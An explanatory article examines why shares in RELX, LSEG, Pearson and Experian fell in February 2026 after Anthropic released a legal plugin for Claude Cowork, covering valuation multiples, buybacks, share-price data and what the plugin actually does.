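# Why RELX, Pearson, LSEG and Experian shares fell after Anthropic released a legal plugin in February 2026

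## What do the four companies sell, and what makes their share prices move?

RELX, Pearson, London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) and Experian are large London-listed companies that sell information, exams and data. On Tuesday 3 February 2026, all four share prices fell sharply. The previous Friday, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, had released eleven add-ons for Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, including a legal plugin for in-house lawyers. The London business newspaper City AM connected the two events in *Anthropic’s new AI legal tool wipes billions off European data stocks*, reporting that the release had unsettled investors who "had long viewed the sector as an AI winner".

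Only RELX has a large legal business, so it is not obvious why a legal plugin would affect all four share prices. The explanation depends on what the companies have in common and on how investors value a company whose customers renew year after year.

### The four businesses

RELX sells information and software to professionals. Its main legal product is LexisNexis, which lawyers use to search court decisions, legislation and commentary. Other parts of the group publish scientific research, help insurers and banks assess risk and fraud, and run trade exhibitions. Law firms, companies, governments and universities subscribe to LexisNexis, mostly under multi-year agreements, according to a RELX filing on the site CapEdge. Subscriptions brought in 54% of the whole group's revenue in 2025, according to RELX's *2025 Annual Report on Form 20-F* (2026). The rest came from exhibitions, single purchases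 and contracts that charge by usage.

Pearson is an education company, and testing is its largest business. It charges candidates per exam for the Pearson Test of English, which people take to prove their English when they apply to migrate. Pearson also runs professional certification exams, tests pupils under contract for US states, and sells digital and printed course material for universities. It operates 41 online schools across 31 US states, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*.

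LSEG owns the London Stock Exchange, but its largest division sells financial data by subscription. Traders, bankers and fund managers use its Workspace terminal to read prices, news and company figures. LSEG had moved about 350,000 users to Workspace by the end of 2025. According to Markets Media's *LSEG more valuable in an AI world*, LSEG used to charge mainly for each person with access (per-seat pricing), but has been moving towards charging for data use or signing agreements that cover a whole firm. It also earns fees when institutions trade and settle on its platforms.

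Experian is a credit bureau. It collects records of how people and businesses repay their debts, and banks buy its credit reports before deciding whether to lend. Lenders, insurers, phone companies and government bodies pay per check, under fixed-term data contracts or through licences, according to Experian's *How we organise our business and our revenue generation model*. Consumers account for 27% of revenue, through paid subscriptions and the commission Experian earns when a member takes out a loan or card on its app.

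RELX competes with Experian and LSEG in part of its business. Experian counts RELX's LexisNexis Risk Solutions among its rivals in credit and fraud data, and LSEG lists RELX as a competitor in checking customers for financial crime. Pearson sells to different buyers from the other three.

### Earnings multiples and de-ratings

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Its price therefore depends on what investors expect the company to earn next year, in ten years and beyond, at least as much as on its latest accounts. When those expectations drop, the price can fall by 10% in a day even if the company has lost no customers.

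Investors usually measure how expensive a share is by its earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. A company that earns 100p a share and trades at 25 times earnings has a share price of 2,500p. If profits never grew and the company paid all of them out, a buyer would wait 25 years to get the money back. Investors accept such a price because they expect profits to grow. The higher the multiple, the more the price depends on profits in distant years, which nobody can predict with confidence.

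If investors become less sure about those later years, they may pay only 20 times earnings. The price then falls 20%, to 2,000p, even though the company still earns 100p. This is a de-rating. The price would also be 2,000p if the multiple had stayed at 25 and earnings had fallen to 80p. The share price alone doesn't show which of the two happened, but the company's later results will. If the multiple stays at 20, earnings must rise to 125p for the price to return to 2,500p, which takes more than two years at 10% growth a year.

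RELX is a real example on a larger scale. Its market value, the price of all its shares together, fell from about £75bn in February 2025, according to RELX's *Fast Facts* (2025), to about £37bn on 19 February 2026, according to RELX's *Fast Facts* (2026). But its adjusted earnings per share, which leave out some accounting costs of past acquisitions, rose from 120.1p for 2024 to 128.5p for 2025, according to RELX's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Dividing each market value by the previous year's adjusted net profit gives a multiple of roughly 33 in early 2025 and 16 a year later. City AM put RELX's fall on 3 February 2026 at close to 11%, so most of the halving must have happened on other days. Most of it came after the July 2025 edition of *Fast Facts*, which still gave a market value of about £71bn.

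### Why investors had paid so much

A multiple of 33 is high by London standards, and RELX had earned it over a long period. In the ten years to the end of 2023, RELX returned 347% to its shareholders in share price gains and dividends together. The FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies on the London market, returned 67%. (LSEG, through its FTSE Russell division, compiles this index, and all four companies belong to it.)

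Investors liked these companies largely because much of their revenue recurs. At LSEG, 73% of income in 2025 was recurring, and in its data division 98% was. Investors can therefore forecast next year's sales with a fairly small error, which is rare. Customers also save little by cancelling. RELX estimates that its products often make up less than 1% of a customer's total costs. A missed precedent or a bad loan can cost far more than the products do. The estimate covers the whole group, so it does not show what a small law firm spends on LexisNexis.

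Investors also prize proprietary data, which a company owns or collects under contract and others cannot copy from public sources. Experian, for instance, runs one of only two databases of vehicle history reports in the United States. A newcomer to credit reporting, even with excellent software, would have to persuade lenders to supply repayment records. RELX is less fully protected from new competitors because it builds its products from a mixture of public records, licensed material, data that customers contribute and its own data.

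A database costs a lot to build but little to sell to another customer, so margins are high. RELX kept 34.8% of its 2025 revenue as adjusted operating profit. LSEG's margin was about 39% on a basis closer to RELX's. Its headline margin of 50.3% uses EBITDA, which measures profit before the cost of wear on equipment and software. Pearson is the exception, with a margin of 17.2%.

High margins also help profits grow faster than sales, if the company holds its costs down. In 2025, RELX's revenue grew by 7% on its preferred measure, its adjusted operating profit by 9%, and its adjusted earnings per share by 10% at constant exchange rates. Investors who expect growth like this to continue for a decade or two will pay a high multiple of earnings for the shares, so the price can fall a long way if they start to doubt it.

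Until 2026 many of them expected AI to make the sequence better. They reasoned that an AI system needs reliable data to give reliable answers, and that these companies held the data. The companies could therefore sell it to a new kind of user and charge existing customers more for products with AI built in. RELX had some evidence that existing customers would pay more. According to its *LexisNexis Legal & Professional FAQ*, customers who moved from an older version of LexisNexis to its successor, Lexis+, typically raised their spending by a double-digit percentage, and the version with AI brought a further increase.

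Outsiders were also optimistic. At an investor event in September 2025, Daniel Kerven of J.P. Morgan's media research team told the head of RELX's legal business that his team was "super excited about the outlook" for LexisNexis, according to a transcript published by RELX (2025). A host is usually polite to a guest, so the remark is weak evidence of how J.P. Morgan valued the shares, but it fits City AM's account of how investors saw the sector.

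LSEG's managers made the same case for financial data. Its *2025 Preliminary Results* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies with which LSEG had already agreed data partnerships. Claude users can access LSEG's data through these partnerships only if they hold a licence for it. Pearson's engineers and some of its business teams used Claude to develop software faster. Pearson's managers also argued that AI would force people to retrain, and that employers would then want trustworthy exams to show who had learned what.

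### Growth, buybacks and daily prices

Companies report several growth rates for the same year, and these can differ widely. RELX's revenue rose by 2% in pounds in 2025, or by 4% without currency changes. Its headline figure, underlying growth, was 7%. This measure excludes the effects of currency changes, acquisitions and disposals. RELX also excludes print and the effect of exhibitions that do not take place every year. LSEG and Experian call a similar measure organic growth. LSEG's was 7.1% for 2025, compared with 5.8% before the adjustments.

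These measures are useful because acquisitions and exchange rates can change a company's reported revenue even when demand for its products hasn't changed. But each company chooses what to exclude. RELX's print revenue fell from £517m to £399m in 2025, and a reader who looks only at underlying growth will miss that.

Earnings per share can also rise without any growth in profit if a company buys back its own shares, because the profit is then divided among fewer of them. A company with a profit of £100m and 100 million shares earns 100p a share. If it buys back two million shares, the same profit comes to about 102p a share. Those two million shares cost £50m at a price of 2,500p, but £40m after a de-rating to 2,000p. The same money therefore buys back more shares when the price is low, which is a bargain if profits don't fall. RELX spent £1.5bn on buybacks in 2025, LSEG £2.1bn and Pearson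 £350m. LSEG gave buybacks as one reason its adjusted earnings per share rose by 15.7% that year, about twice as fast as its income.

Reported falls for 3 February can differ depending on whether they use intraday or closing prices. An intraday price is the price at some moment during the trading session, and the closing price is the official price at the end of it. Suppose a share closed at 2,000p on Monday, fell to 1,700p at noon on Tuesday and closed that day at 1,800p. A report written at noon would give the fall as 15%, and one written after the close would give it as 10%. Both figures are correct, but only closing prices allow a fair comparison between companies or between days.

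## What did Anthropic release?

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released eleven plugins, which are packages of written instructions, commands and connections that adapt a general AI agent to one kind of work. The agent is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had launched on 12 January, according to LawSites' *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026). A user gives Cowork access to a folder on their computer and describes a job, such as drafting a report. Cowork then plans the steps and reads, edits and creates files until it has finished.

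The legal plugin was one of eleven. The others covered sales, finance, marketing, customer support, product management, data analysis, biology research, personal productivity, searching a company's files, and building more plugins. None was for teaching or credit checks. Anthropic wrote in *Customize Cowork with plugins* that its staff had built and used all eleven. It published them as open source, so anyone could copy and change them. Paying Claude users could run them in Cowork as a "research preview", or early version.

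LawSites dates the release to 30 January, as do Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* and the rest of the early coverage that names a day. Some accounts give a later date. *AI and the legal profession* (Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, 2026), for example, gives 2 February. The shares fell on 3 February, so investors had more time to read about the plugins than the later date implies.

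### The four parts of a plugin

A plugin can contain skills, connectors, slash commands and sub-agents. A skill is a set of written instructions for one type of task, such as reviewing a confidentiality agreement. A connector links Claude to another system, such as a company's email or document store, so that Claude can search it. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. A slash command is a shortcut that the user types to start a set procedure. A sub-agent does one small job for Claude, such as checking a citation.

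All of these are files that a user can open and edit. Simple skills are plain text with no code, according to *Claude for the legal industry*, Anthropic's guide for legal teams. A lawyer who dislikes an instruction can rewrite it or ask Claude to. *Legal Productivity Plugin*, Anthropic's documentation for the legal plugin, lists five command files, six skill files and a file of connector settings, but no sub-agents.

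The plugin runs on the existing Claude model. *Claude Cowork Legal Plugin*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes it as a set of good prompts and workflow maps. Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the prompts would work with any large language model and resembled ones that law firms already used. He said the difference was that Cowork could read files on the lawyer's own computer and connect to the firm's other systems.

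LawSites also called the plugin "rather simple", but saw something new in an AI model developer selling it. Until then, these developers had mostly supplied their models to legal software companies, which added the instructions and sold the result to lawyers. Now Anthropic was offering the model and the instructions together.

### Five commands for company lawyers

Anthropic wrote the legal plugin for in-house lawyers, who work for a company and not for a law firm. Much of their week goes on routine contracts with suppliers and customers. The plugin has five commands, according to Anthropic's *Legal*, its product page:

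- /review-contract compares a contract, clause by clause, with the company's playbook, which is its written list of the terms it wants and the terms it will accept. Claude gives each clause a green, yellow or red flag and suggests redlines (changes to the wording).
- /triage-nda sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which companies promise to keep each other's information confidential. Claude marks each one for standard approval, a lawyer's review or a full review.
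- /vendor-check looks through the connected systems for existing agreements with a supplier and reports their main terms and expiry dates.
- /brief writes a morning summary of legal matters, a research note on a legal question, or a quick briefing on an incident.
- /respond drafts replies to common requests from the company's own templates. One example is a request from a member of the public to see the personal data that the company holds on them.

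These commands cover work that a legal department does many times a month. In the documentation's example for /triage-nda, a salesperson sends in an NDA from a possible customer, and it goes on for signature if the result is green. Under the default playbook, an NDA should bind both sides and last two or three years, or five for trade secrets.

The company has to supply much of the information that tailors the answers to it. If it has not written a playbook, Claude offers to help create one or reviews the contract against general commercial standards and labels the review as based on them. If a connector is missing, Claude says so and suggests a manual check.

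### How the plugin reviews a liability cap

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other if something goes wrong. The default playbook's standard position is a cap of 12 months of fees that applies to both sides. Anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract without a cap goes to a more senior lawyer.

Suppose a company wants to buy software for $10,000 a month, and its lawyer runs /review-contract on the supplier's draft. The standard cap is $120,000, and the acceptable range is $60,000 to $240,000. The table applies these figures to three example clauses from Anthropic's *contract-review skill*, the instructions behind the command.

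| Clause in the draft | Cap | Flag | What the lawyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months of fees | $180,000 | Green | A note that the clause is better than the standard, with no need to negotiate |
| 6 months of fees | $60,000 | Yellow | New wording, a fallback position, and the business effect of accepting the clause as it stands |
| No cap for either side | None | Red | The specific risk, the possible exposure, the usual market wording, and advice on who should decide |

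The six-month clause gets a yellow flag. It is within the acceptable range, so the lawyer can agree to it without asking anyone senior, but it is only half the standard and worth trying to improve. A three-month cap would be outside the range and get a red flag. Having no cap would make the customer's own liability unlimited too in this contract, so it may be less attractive to the customer than it sounds.

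An eighteen-month cap is better than the standard for the customer, who can recover more, but worse for the supplier. Anthropic's *review-contract* therefore instructs Claude to begin by asking which side the user is on, when the deal must close and what worries them most. Claude must also read the whole contract before flagging anything, because one clause can soften or cancel another.

The lawyer receives a report that opens with the three to five most important issues. It then goes through each major clause, summarizing the contract's wording, the playbook's position and the gap between the two. For the six-month cap, Claude would quote the supplier's sentence and propose 12 months instead. It would also suggest a fallback, perhaps nine months, and write a sentence or two of explanation that the lawyer could send to the supplier. The report ends with a negotiation strategy and next steps.

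All this describes what Anthropic has instructed Claude to do. The instructions can't show how reliably Claude does it on a long, badly drafted contract.

### What the launch version lacked

The plugin came with connectors for Slack, Box, Egnyte, Atlassian and Microsoft 365. LawSites listed the same connectors in the week the shares fell, naming Atlassian's product Jira, so they weren't added later. They give Claude access to material the customer already has, including workplace messages in Slack, files in Box and Egnyte, project records in Jira, and email, calendars and documents in Microsoft 365.

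None of the five supplied the kind of content the four London companies sell. The plugin had no case-law database to match LexisNexis, no market data like LSEG's, no credit files like Experian's, and no courses or exams like Pearson's. The documentation also mentions software for managing contracts, customer records and electronic signatures as optional connections, but these too mainly hold a company's own records. The gap was most obvious in the /brief command, which let Claude write a note on a legal question without giving it a collection of court decisions to search.

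Anthropic also states that the plugin does not provide legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its output before anyone relies on it. The default positions reflect US law and practice, particularly in Delaware, New York and California. A company in Britain or the EU must rewrite the playbook for its own law before using the plugin, although the default allows contracts to be governed by the law of England and Wales.

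Kozaris and her co-authors, who work at the Australian law firm Allens, tested the plugin in February. At first they could run it only on a Mac, because Cowork did not yet work on Windows. They found the plugin well made for an early version, but judged that specialist legal AI products had deeper legal features, were easier for lawyers to use and protected data better. They also expected legal teams without technical staff to struggle to get much value from it in the short term.

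People who had run legal departments' software disagreed about how much the plugin offered. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Mark Allen of the property website Zillow said that some legal software added little beyond prompts, so departments might save money by building on an AI subscription that their company already had. Sheena Ferrari, who had led legal operations at Snap, said she would need to hire someone to set the plugin up. Jenn McCarron, formerly of Netflix, pointed out that few of the largest US companies were using automatic NDA sorting at all, even though other suppliers sold it. (Bloomberg Law sells competing software, and McCarron co-founded a contracts company.)

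Another weakness for large departments was that, at launch, Cowork saved each plugin on the user's own machine. Anthropic promised to add better ways to share plugins across an organisation in the following weeks.

### From one legal plugin to Claude for Legal

Anthropic soon began connecting Claude to existing legal products. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reports that on 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with the online legal services company LegalZoom, the legal AI start-up Harvey, and Intapp, which makes software for professional firms. In April it released a trial version of Claude for Microsoft Word, where lawyers already drafted contracts, and gave contract review as the first example of its use.

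Anthropic followed with a much larger release on 12 May, Claude for Legal, which consisted of 12 new plugins and more than 20 connectors (*Claude per il settore legale*, 2026). Nine plugins cover areas of legal work, including employment, privacy, intellectual property and litigation. The corporate plugin, for instance, searches a takeover target's documents for problems and tracks what remains to be done before the deal closes. The other three are for law students, for legal clinics and for finding skills that other users have written. Each plugin starts with a short interview about the team's playbook and house style.

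The new connectors also gave Claude access to case law. The Free Law Project's connector covers millions of US court opinions, and Legal Data Hunter's covers more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions. Thomson Reuters, RELX's main rival in legal research, connected Claude to CoCounsel Legal, an AI product that draws on its Westlaw database. CoCounsel also runs on Claude.

Most of this material still belongs to other organisations. Claude subscribers may need a separate account or a paid plan with a connector's provider, according to Anthropic's current documentation. LexisNexis was not among the connectors that Anthropic described in May. It had instead added the legal plugin to its own AI product, Protégé, on 24 February.

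LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) called the May release "considerably more substantial" than the first plugin, which it described as relatively modest in retrospect. According to Legal IT Insider's *Claude for Legal*, a lawyer could in theory ask Claude to review a contract, find supporting authority in Westlaw, draft amendments and send the result for signature through DocuSign. The release also brought Anthropic closer to competing with its own partners. DeFelice of the legal consultancy Harbor called the overlap with legal AI companies built on Claude "obvious" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*.

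Anthropic said in May that lawyers had become the most engaged Cowork users of any office profession, but it gave no usage figures. In its guide for legal teams, it reports that its own lawyers cut the time for a privacy impact assessment, which checks how a project handles personal data, from about two hours to 30 minutes. These figures come from the company selling the product, and they concern documents that follow a standard pattern. Anthropic advises in the guide against starting with novel or high-stakes matters unless lawyers review the work closely, and it warns of invented citations.

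By the autumn, legal teams were asking most often for simpler set-up and easier sharing, both of which the first version lacked. Anthropic responded on 28 October with ready-made artifacts, interactive trackers and dashboards that open with a worked example, according to its *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026). One compares a batch of contracts with the company's standard terms and sends each exception to the person who can approve it. Another checks the quotations and page references in a legal document against its sources. By then, Anthropic had also added more than 60 legal connectors since May, including one for Bloomberg Law.

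In late November 2026 the legal product did far more than the five commands it had in January. According to Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, Claude can now mark up a contract in Word with tracked changes, compare the law of several countries in one table and route colleagues' legal questions to the right lawyer. Plugins now work in ordinary Claude chats as well as in Cowork, and an organisation can install them for all its staff. Anthropic still describes Claude's contract work as a first pass, with a lawyer making the decisions.

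## How far did the shares fall on 3 and 4 February?

By the close of trading on Tuesday 3 February, RELX shares had fallen 14.4%, LSEG 12.8%, Pearson 7.7% and Experian 6.8%. Many published accounts give other figures. City AM, for example, gives lunchtime falls of 11% for RELX and around 4% for Pearson. RELX, Pearson and LSEG all fell further that afternoon. On Wednesday, RELX and LSEG traded lower still for part of the day.

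### Midday and closing figures

The closing prices below come from MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*, which carries the end-of-day report from the news agency Alliance News. The report lists the day's biggest fallers with their closing prices and the change in pence. RELX, for instance, ended down 371p at 2,214p, so it must have closed at 2,585p on Monday and fallen 14.4%.

The falls just before noon come from Sharecast News' *London midday* (2026). Those for 12:30 come from Sharecast News' *Relx, Pearson and Informa slide as Anthropic launches AI legal tool* (2026), except Experian's, which comes from City AM and has no exact time.

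| Company | Monday's close | Fall just before noon | Fall at about 12:30 | Tuesday's close | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 2,585p | 10.3% | 11% | 2,214p | 14.4% |
| LSEG | 8,234p | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7,180p | 12.8% |
| Pearson | 969.6p | 4.2% | 4% | 894.6p | 7.7% |
| Experian | 2,740p | 6.4% | more than 7% | 2,555p | 6.8% |

The closing figures are a better guide than the midday ones because the ranking of the falls changed in the afternoon. Just before noon, Experian had fallen further than LSEG, but by the close LSEG's fall was nearly twice Experian's. About 60% of LSEG's fall came in the afternoon, compared with 28% of RELX's.

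Sharecast's midday prices and percentages also imply the same Monday close for each company as Alliance News' evening list. The gap between 4% and 7.7% for Pearson therefore reflects a change in its share price during the afternoon, not an error in either figure.

Some closing reports still differ slightly. Lakshmi (2026) reported falls of 15% for RELX and 12.7% for LSEG in the Reuters article *FTSE 100 retreats from record high as tech selloff offsets gains in miners*. A 15% fall would put RELX at about 2,197p, only 17p below its official close. The London exchange sets that close in a short auction after normal trading ends at 16:30, so a reporter who uses the last price before the auction can get a different percentage.

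### Experian's two closing figures

Experian's fall is less certain because MoneyAM's page gives two different figures. In the text, Experian "slumped 8.3%", but in the list at the end it is down 185p at 2,555p, a fall of 6.8%. The next day, Evans (2026) gave 8% in *AI software sell-off*, a report for the investment platform interactive investor.

The list is more likely to be right, because it ranks the five biggest fallers by percentage and puts Experian fifth, behind Pearson at 7.7% and the investment firm ICG at 8.2%. A fall of 8.3% would have put Experian third.

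An 8.3% fall would mean a price of about 2,513p, and the shares traded around that level during the day. Experian's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) records that the company paid between 2,462p and 2,728p for its own shares on Tuesday. The lowest price was 10.1% below Monday's close, so the shares had recovered part of their loss by the evening. The 8.3% was probably the fall at some point before the close.

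### What the buyback notices add

All four companies were buying back their own shares that week. A London-listed company must announce such purchases through a regulatory news service. The notices give the highest, lowest and average price the company paid each day, and some give the time of every purchase to the second. They don't give the closing price, and the shares may have traded slightly above or below the prices the company paid. But the notices come from the companies themselves, and they cover trading between the midday reports and the close.

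The RELX figures come from RELX's *Transactions in own shares* (2026) for 3 February and its notices for 2 and 4 February. The LSEG figures come from LSEG's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) for 3 February and its notices for the same two days.

| Company and date | Highest price paid | Lowest price paid | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELX, 2 February | 2,622p | 2,585p | 2,604p |
| RELX, 3 February | 2,563p | 2,145p | 2,336p |
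| RELX, 4 February | 2,245p | 2,116.5p | 2,174p |
| LSEG, 2 February | 8,326p | 8,120p | 8,221p |
| LSEG, 3 February | 8,278p | 7,148p | 7,685p |
| LSEG, 4 February | 7,202p | 6,696p | 7,054p |

RELX's share price moved little on Monday, the first trading day after Anthropic released the plugins. The prices the company paid for its own shares that day stayed within a 37p range, compared with 418p on Tuesday.

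All four closing prices for Tuesday are within the range that each company paid for its own shares that day, according to the notices. Pearson's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) lists purchases up to 16:28, the last of them at 894.8p, which is 0.2p above the official close of 894.6p.

### How Tuesday's session unfolded

RELX shares opened slightly lower on Tuesday, then slid over the next six hours. RELX first bought its own shares that day 26 seconds after the market opened at 08:00, paying 2,563p, which was less than 1% below Monday's close and the most it paid all day. It paid 2,499p at about 09:00, 2,438p at 10:00 and 2,339p at 11:00, 9.5% below Monday's close. The price was steadier for the next hour, then fell again, and at 14:00 RELX paid 2,210p, 14.5% below Monday's close.

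US markets opened at 14:30 London time. At 14:45 RELX bought shares at 2,145p, the lowest price it paid that day and 17% below Monday's close. Less than five minutes later it paid 2,210p. The price fell again to around 2,150p shortly after 16:00, and RELX made its last purchase at 16:14 for 2,166p. The official close was 48p higher at 2,214p, so the price must have risen in the last quarter of an hour or in the closing auction.

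Accurate reports therefore put RELX's fall on the same day at 10%, 11%, 14%, 16% or 17%. During the session, RELX was heading for its largest one-day fall since 1988. Its closing price was the lowest in more than three years, according to Evans.

LSEG's shares were steadier early on Tuesday. The company paid as much as 8,278p for them that day, 44p above Monday's close, so they were up for a time. They closed only 32p above the lowest price it paid, without a late recovery like RELX's.

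The wider London market hardly fell. The FTSE 100 reached a record of 10,373.28 points in the morning, was down 0.4% by midday, and closed 0.26% lower at 10,314.59. Mining shares rose with gold and copper prices, with Anglo American gaining more than 7%, and offset much of the data companies' losses. Lakshmi reported that the narrower UK technology index, which had no miners, fell 11.8%.

### Wednesday 4 February

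On Wednesday the FTSE 100 rose 0.85% to a record close of 10,402.34, according to Sharecast News' *London close* (2026). Gains at other companies, including drug company GSK and betting group Entain, outweighed a second day of selling in software and data shares.

RELX shares stood at 2,153p when Evans published his report early that afternoon. This was 2.8% below Tuesday's close and, after Tuesday's 14.4% fall, 16.7% below Monday's. The lowest price RELX paid for its own shares on Wednesday was 2,116.5p, 18.1% below Monday's close. It also paid as much as 2,245p, so the shares were above Tuesday's close at some point that day.

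LSEG fell below 7,000p during the day, and at one point the company paid 6,696p a share, 18.7% less than Monday's close. A report carried by MoneyAM (2026) on Thursday has LSEG up 416p at 7,586p, so it had closed at 7,170p on Wednesday, only 10p lower than on Tuesday. Treating "below 7,000p" as the result of the two sessions would overstate the fall by at least two percentage points.

Experian was also lower around midday on Wednesday, but its losses were small. According to its notice, the company bought its own shares that day at an average of 2,551p, 4p below Tuesday's close. Sage, the British accounting software company, had fallen 6.5% on Tuesday, and Thursday's prices imply that it lost roughly another 6% on Wednesday.

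The lower prices meant the companies' buybacks bought more shares per pound. RELX spent about £9.8m on Monday and got 375,735 shares. On Wednesday it spent about £9.4m and got 431,217, or 15% more shares for 4% less money. LSEG spent a little over £20m on each day and got 18% more shares on Wednesday than on Monday.

### What the falls were worth

RELX, LSEG and Experian also state in their notices how many shares they have, so we can calculate how much market value each company lost. RELX had about 1,817 million shares, and each fell 371p on Tuesday, which reduced its market value by about £6.7bn from £47bn. LSEG had about 507 million shares, and its market value fell by £5.3bn from nearly £42bn. Experian had about 917 million shares, and its market value fell by £1.7bn from roughly £25bn.

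RELX, LSEG and Experian together lost almost £14bn of market value in one day. Pearson is much smaller and would add comparatively little. The losses look smaller at midday prices than at closing prices. LSEG, for example, was down only about £2.1bn at noon but about £5.3bn by the close.

The calculation applies the price of the shares traded on Tuesday to all the companies' shares. The companies themselves did not lose this money, and shareholders who kept their shares made a paper loss, which a later rise could reverse.

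Such a rise has to be larger, in percentage terms, than the fall. If a share drops 14%, from 100p to 86p, it must gain 14p to get back to 100p, and 14p is 16.3% of 86p. The same calculation with the exact closing prices gives the rise that each company needed to return to its Monday close:

- RELX needed 16.8%.
- LSEG needed 14.7%.
- Pearson needed 8.4%.
- Experian needed 7.2%.

The difference between a percentage fall and the percentage rise needed to reverse it grows with the size of the fall. At RELX's lowest purchase price on Tuesday, the shares were down 17% and needed to rise 20.5% to recover.

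### Companies outside London

Two foreign companies with large legal businesses fell about as far as RELX. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of professional information, was down 8.8% at 12:30 London time and 13% at the end of the day. Thomson Reuters was down 16% around the London close, with several hours of North American trading left. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reports that its fall in Toronto passed 17% during the session. Legal work brought in roughly half of Thomson Reuters' revenue in its latest quarter, so investors had an obvious reason to react to a legal plugin.

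The size of a company's legal business does not explain how far its shares fell. Evans pointed out that the business of LSEG, a financial data company, did not overlap with Anthropic's product at all, yet LSEG closed down 12.8%, almost the same as Wolters Kluwer. Evans also noted poor sessions for two American competitors of LSEG, S&P Global and FactSet. The US software index fell 4.6% on the day, to its lowest level since April 2025.

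### The Finsbury trust

The sell-off hit Finsbury Growth & Income Trust especially hard. Run by the fund manager Nick Train, it is an investment trust, a listed company that spreads its investors' money across shares in other companies. Finsbury held shares in few companies, and its four largest holdings were Sage, Experian, LSEG and RELX.

RELX and LSEG made up more than a fifth of the portfolio at the end of 2025. Sage and Experian were even larger holdings, so the four together probably made up more than two fifths. At those weights, their falls at Tuesday's close would by themselves have cut the portfolio's value by roughly 4%.

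The trust's shares were down by 3.6% at 752p by midday on Tuesday, and later by more than 5%. A trust's share price can fall further than the value of its holdings if investors also become less willing to own the trust. On Wednesday another of its main holdings, the property website Rightmove, was down almost 5% at midday, the biggest fall in the FTSE 100.

Train had recently told the trust's investors that RELX and LSEG were likely to benefit significantly from AI, though he acknowledged that many investors believed the opposite. Both shares had already done badly in the second half of 2025. He saw their lower valuations as an opportunity, but wanted more confirmation, such as faster revenue growth in 2026.

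## Did the legal plugin cause the fall?

The plugin release is the most likely trigger for the sell-off on 3 February, but it accounts for only part of shareholders' losses by then. RELX had already lost more than a third of its market value in the previous twelve months. The release also explains the falls at legal publishers better than those at LSEG, Pearson and Experian, which don't sell legal research.

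### Who blamed the plugin

Traders, analysts and reporters connected the falls to Anthropic on the day they happened. Sharecast News' *FTSE falls as a host of stocks hit by AI worries* (2026) and the Alliance News report on MoneyAM both linked the falls to the legal plugin. Neither mentioned any news from RELX, LSEG, Pearson or Experian that could explain the falls.

Some investors gave the same explanation in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, a news-agency report on a LexisNexis site. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, said the plugin had accelerated an already deepening debate about companies like RELX. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments in Toronto, connected the plugin to the fall in Thomson Reuters' shares, but added, "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later."

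These people deal with buyers and sellers all day, so their view is some evidence. But they gave it within hours, and anyone who has to explain a falling price will look for news that fits. According to the same report, only "some investors" considered Anthropic the main cause.

The size of the falls is better evidence. If investors were reacting to a legal product, companies that depend on legal customers should have fallen furthest, and most of them did. LegalZoom fell about 19%, and Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer each fell at least 13%. FactSet and Morningstar, which sell financial data and research, fell 9% and 8%, not much more than Pearson and Experian. RELX and Wolters Kluwer also fell first, according to Marchese.

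LSEG fell almost as far as Wolters Kluwer, although it sells no legal research. Anthropic released a finance plugin on the same day, so investors may have been reacting to the whole set of plugins. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, referred to "new legal and financial tools" as the trigger. The finance plugin could account for some of LSEG's fall, but not for the falls at Pearson and Experian, whose businesses had no matching plugin.

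The companies most threatened by the plugin were probably not publicly traded. Richard Tromans, a legal technology strategist quoted by Bloomberg Law, thought it might displace suppliers of basic contract review. Most of these suppliers are private, so investors who expected them to suffer had no shares in them to sell.

### Why Tuesday and not Monday?

Anthropic released the plugins on Friday. Investors had the weekend and all of Monday to react, but RELX shares barely moved that day.

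A similar delay followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. The Chinese company released it on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which moved prices almost immediately in July 2026. Investors may need time to decide what a release means, particularly when the developer presents it as a routine product update.

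The precedent makes the delay less of a problem but also makes the theory harder to disprove. AI companies release something most weeks, so if a fall can come on the day of a release or a week later, an analyst can find a release to match almost any fall.

RELX's share price also slid for six hours on Tuesday, whereas a surprise announcement usually moves a price at once. The slow fall suggests that an interpretation of the news was spreading among investors, or that large holders were selling in stages.

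Another objection concerns the launch of Claude Cowork, a more important product than the plugins that run on it. Goodman wrote that this launch, on 12 January, "did not rattle the markets". That is true of RELX, at least in the sense that no day in January brought a fall as large as the one on 3 February, but American software shares did fall. In the week after the launch Intuit, which makes tax software, lost 16%, and Adobe and Salesforce each lost more than 11%, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022*. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) linked the falls to Cowork on 18 January.

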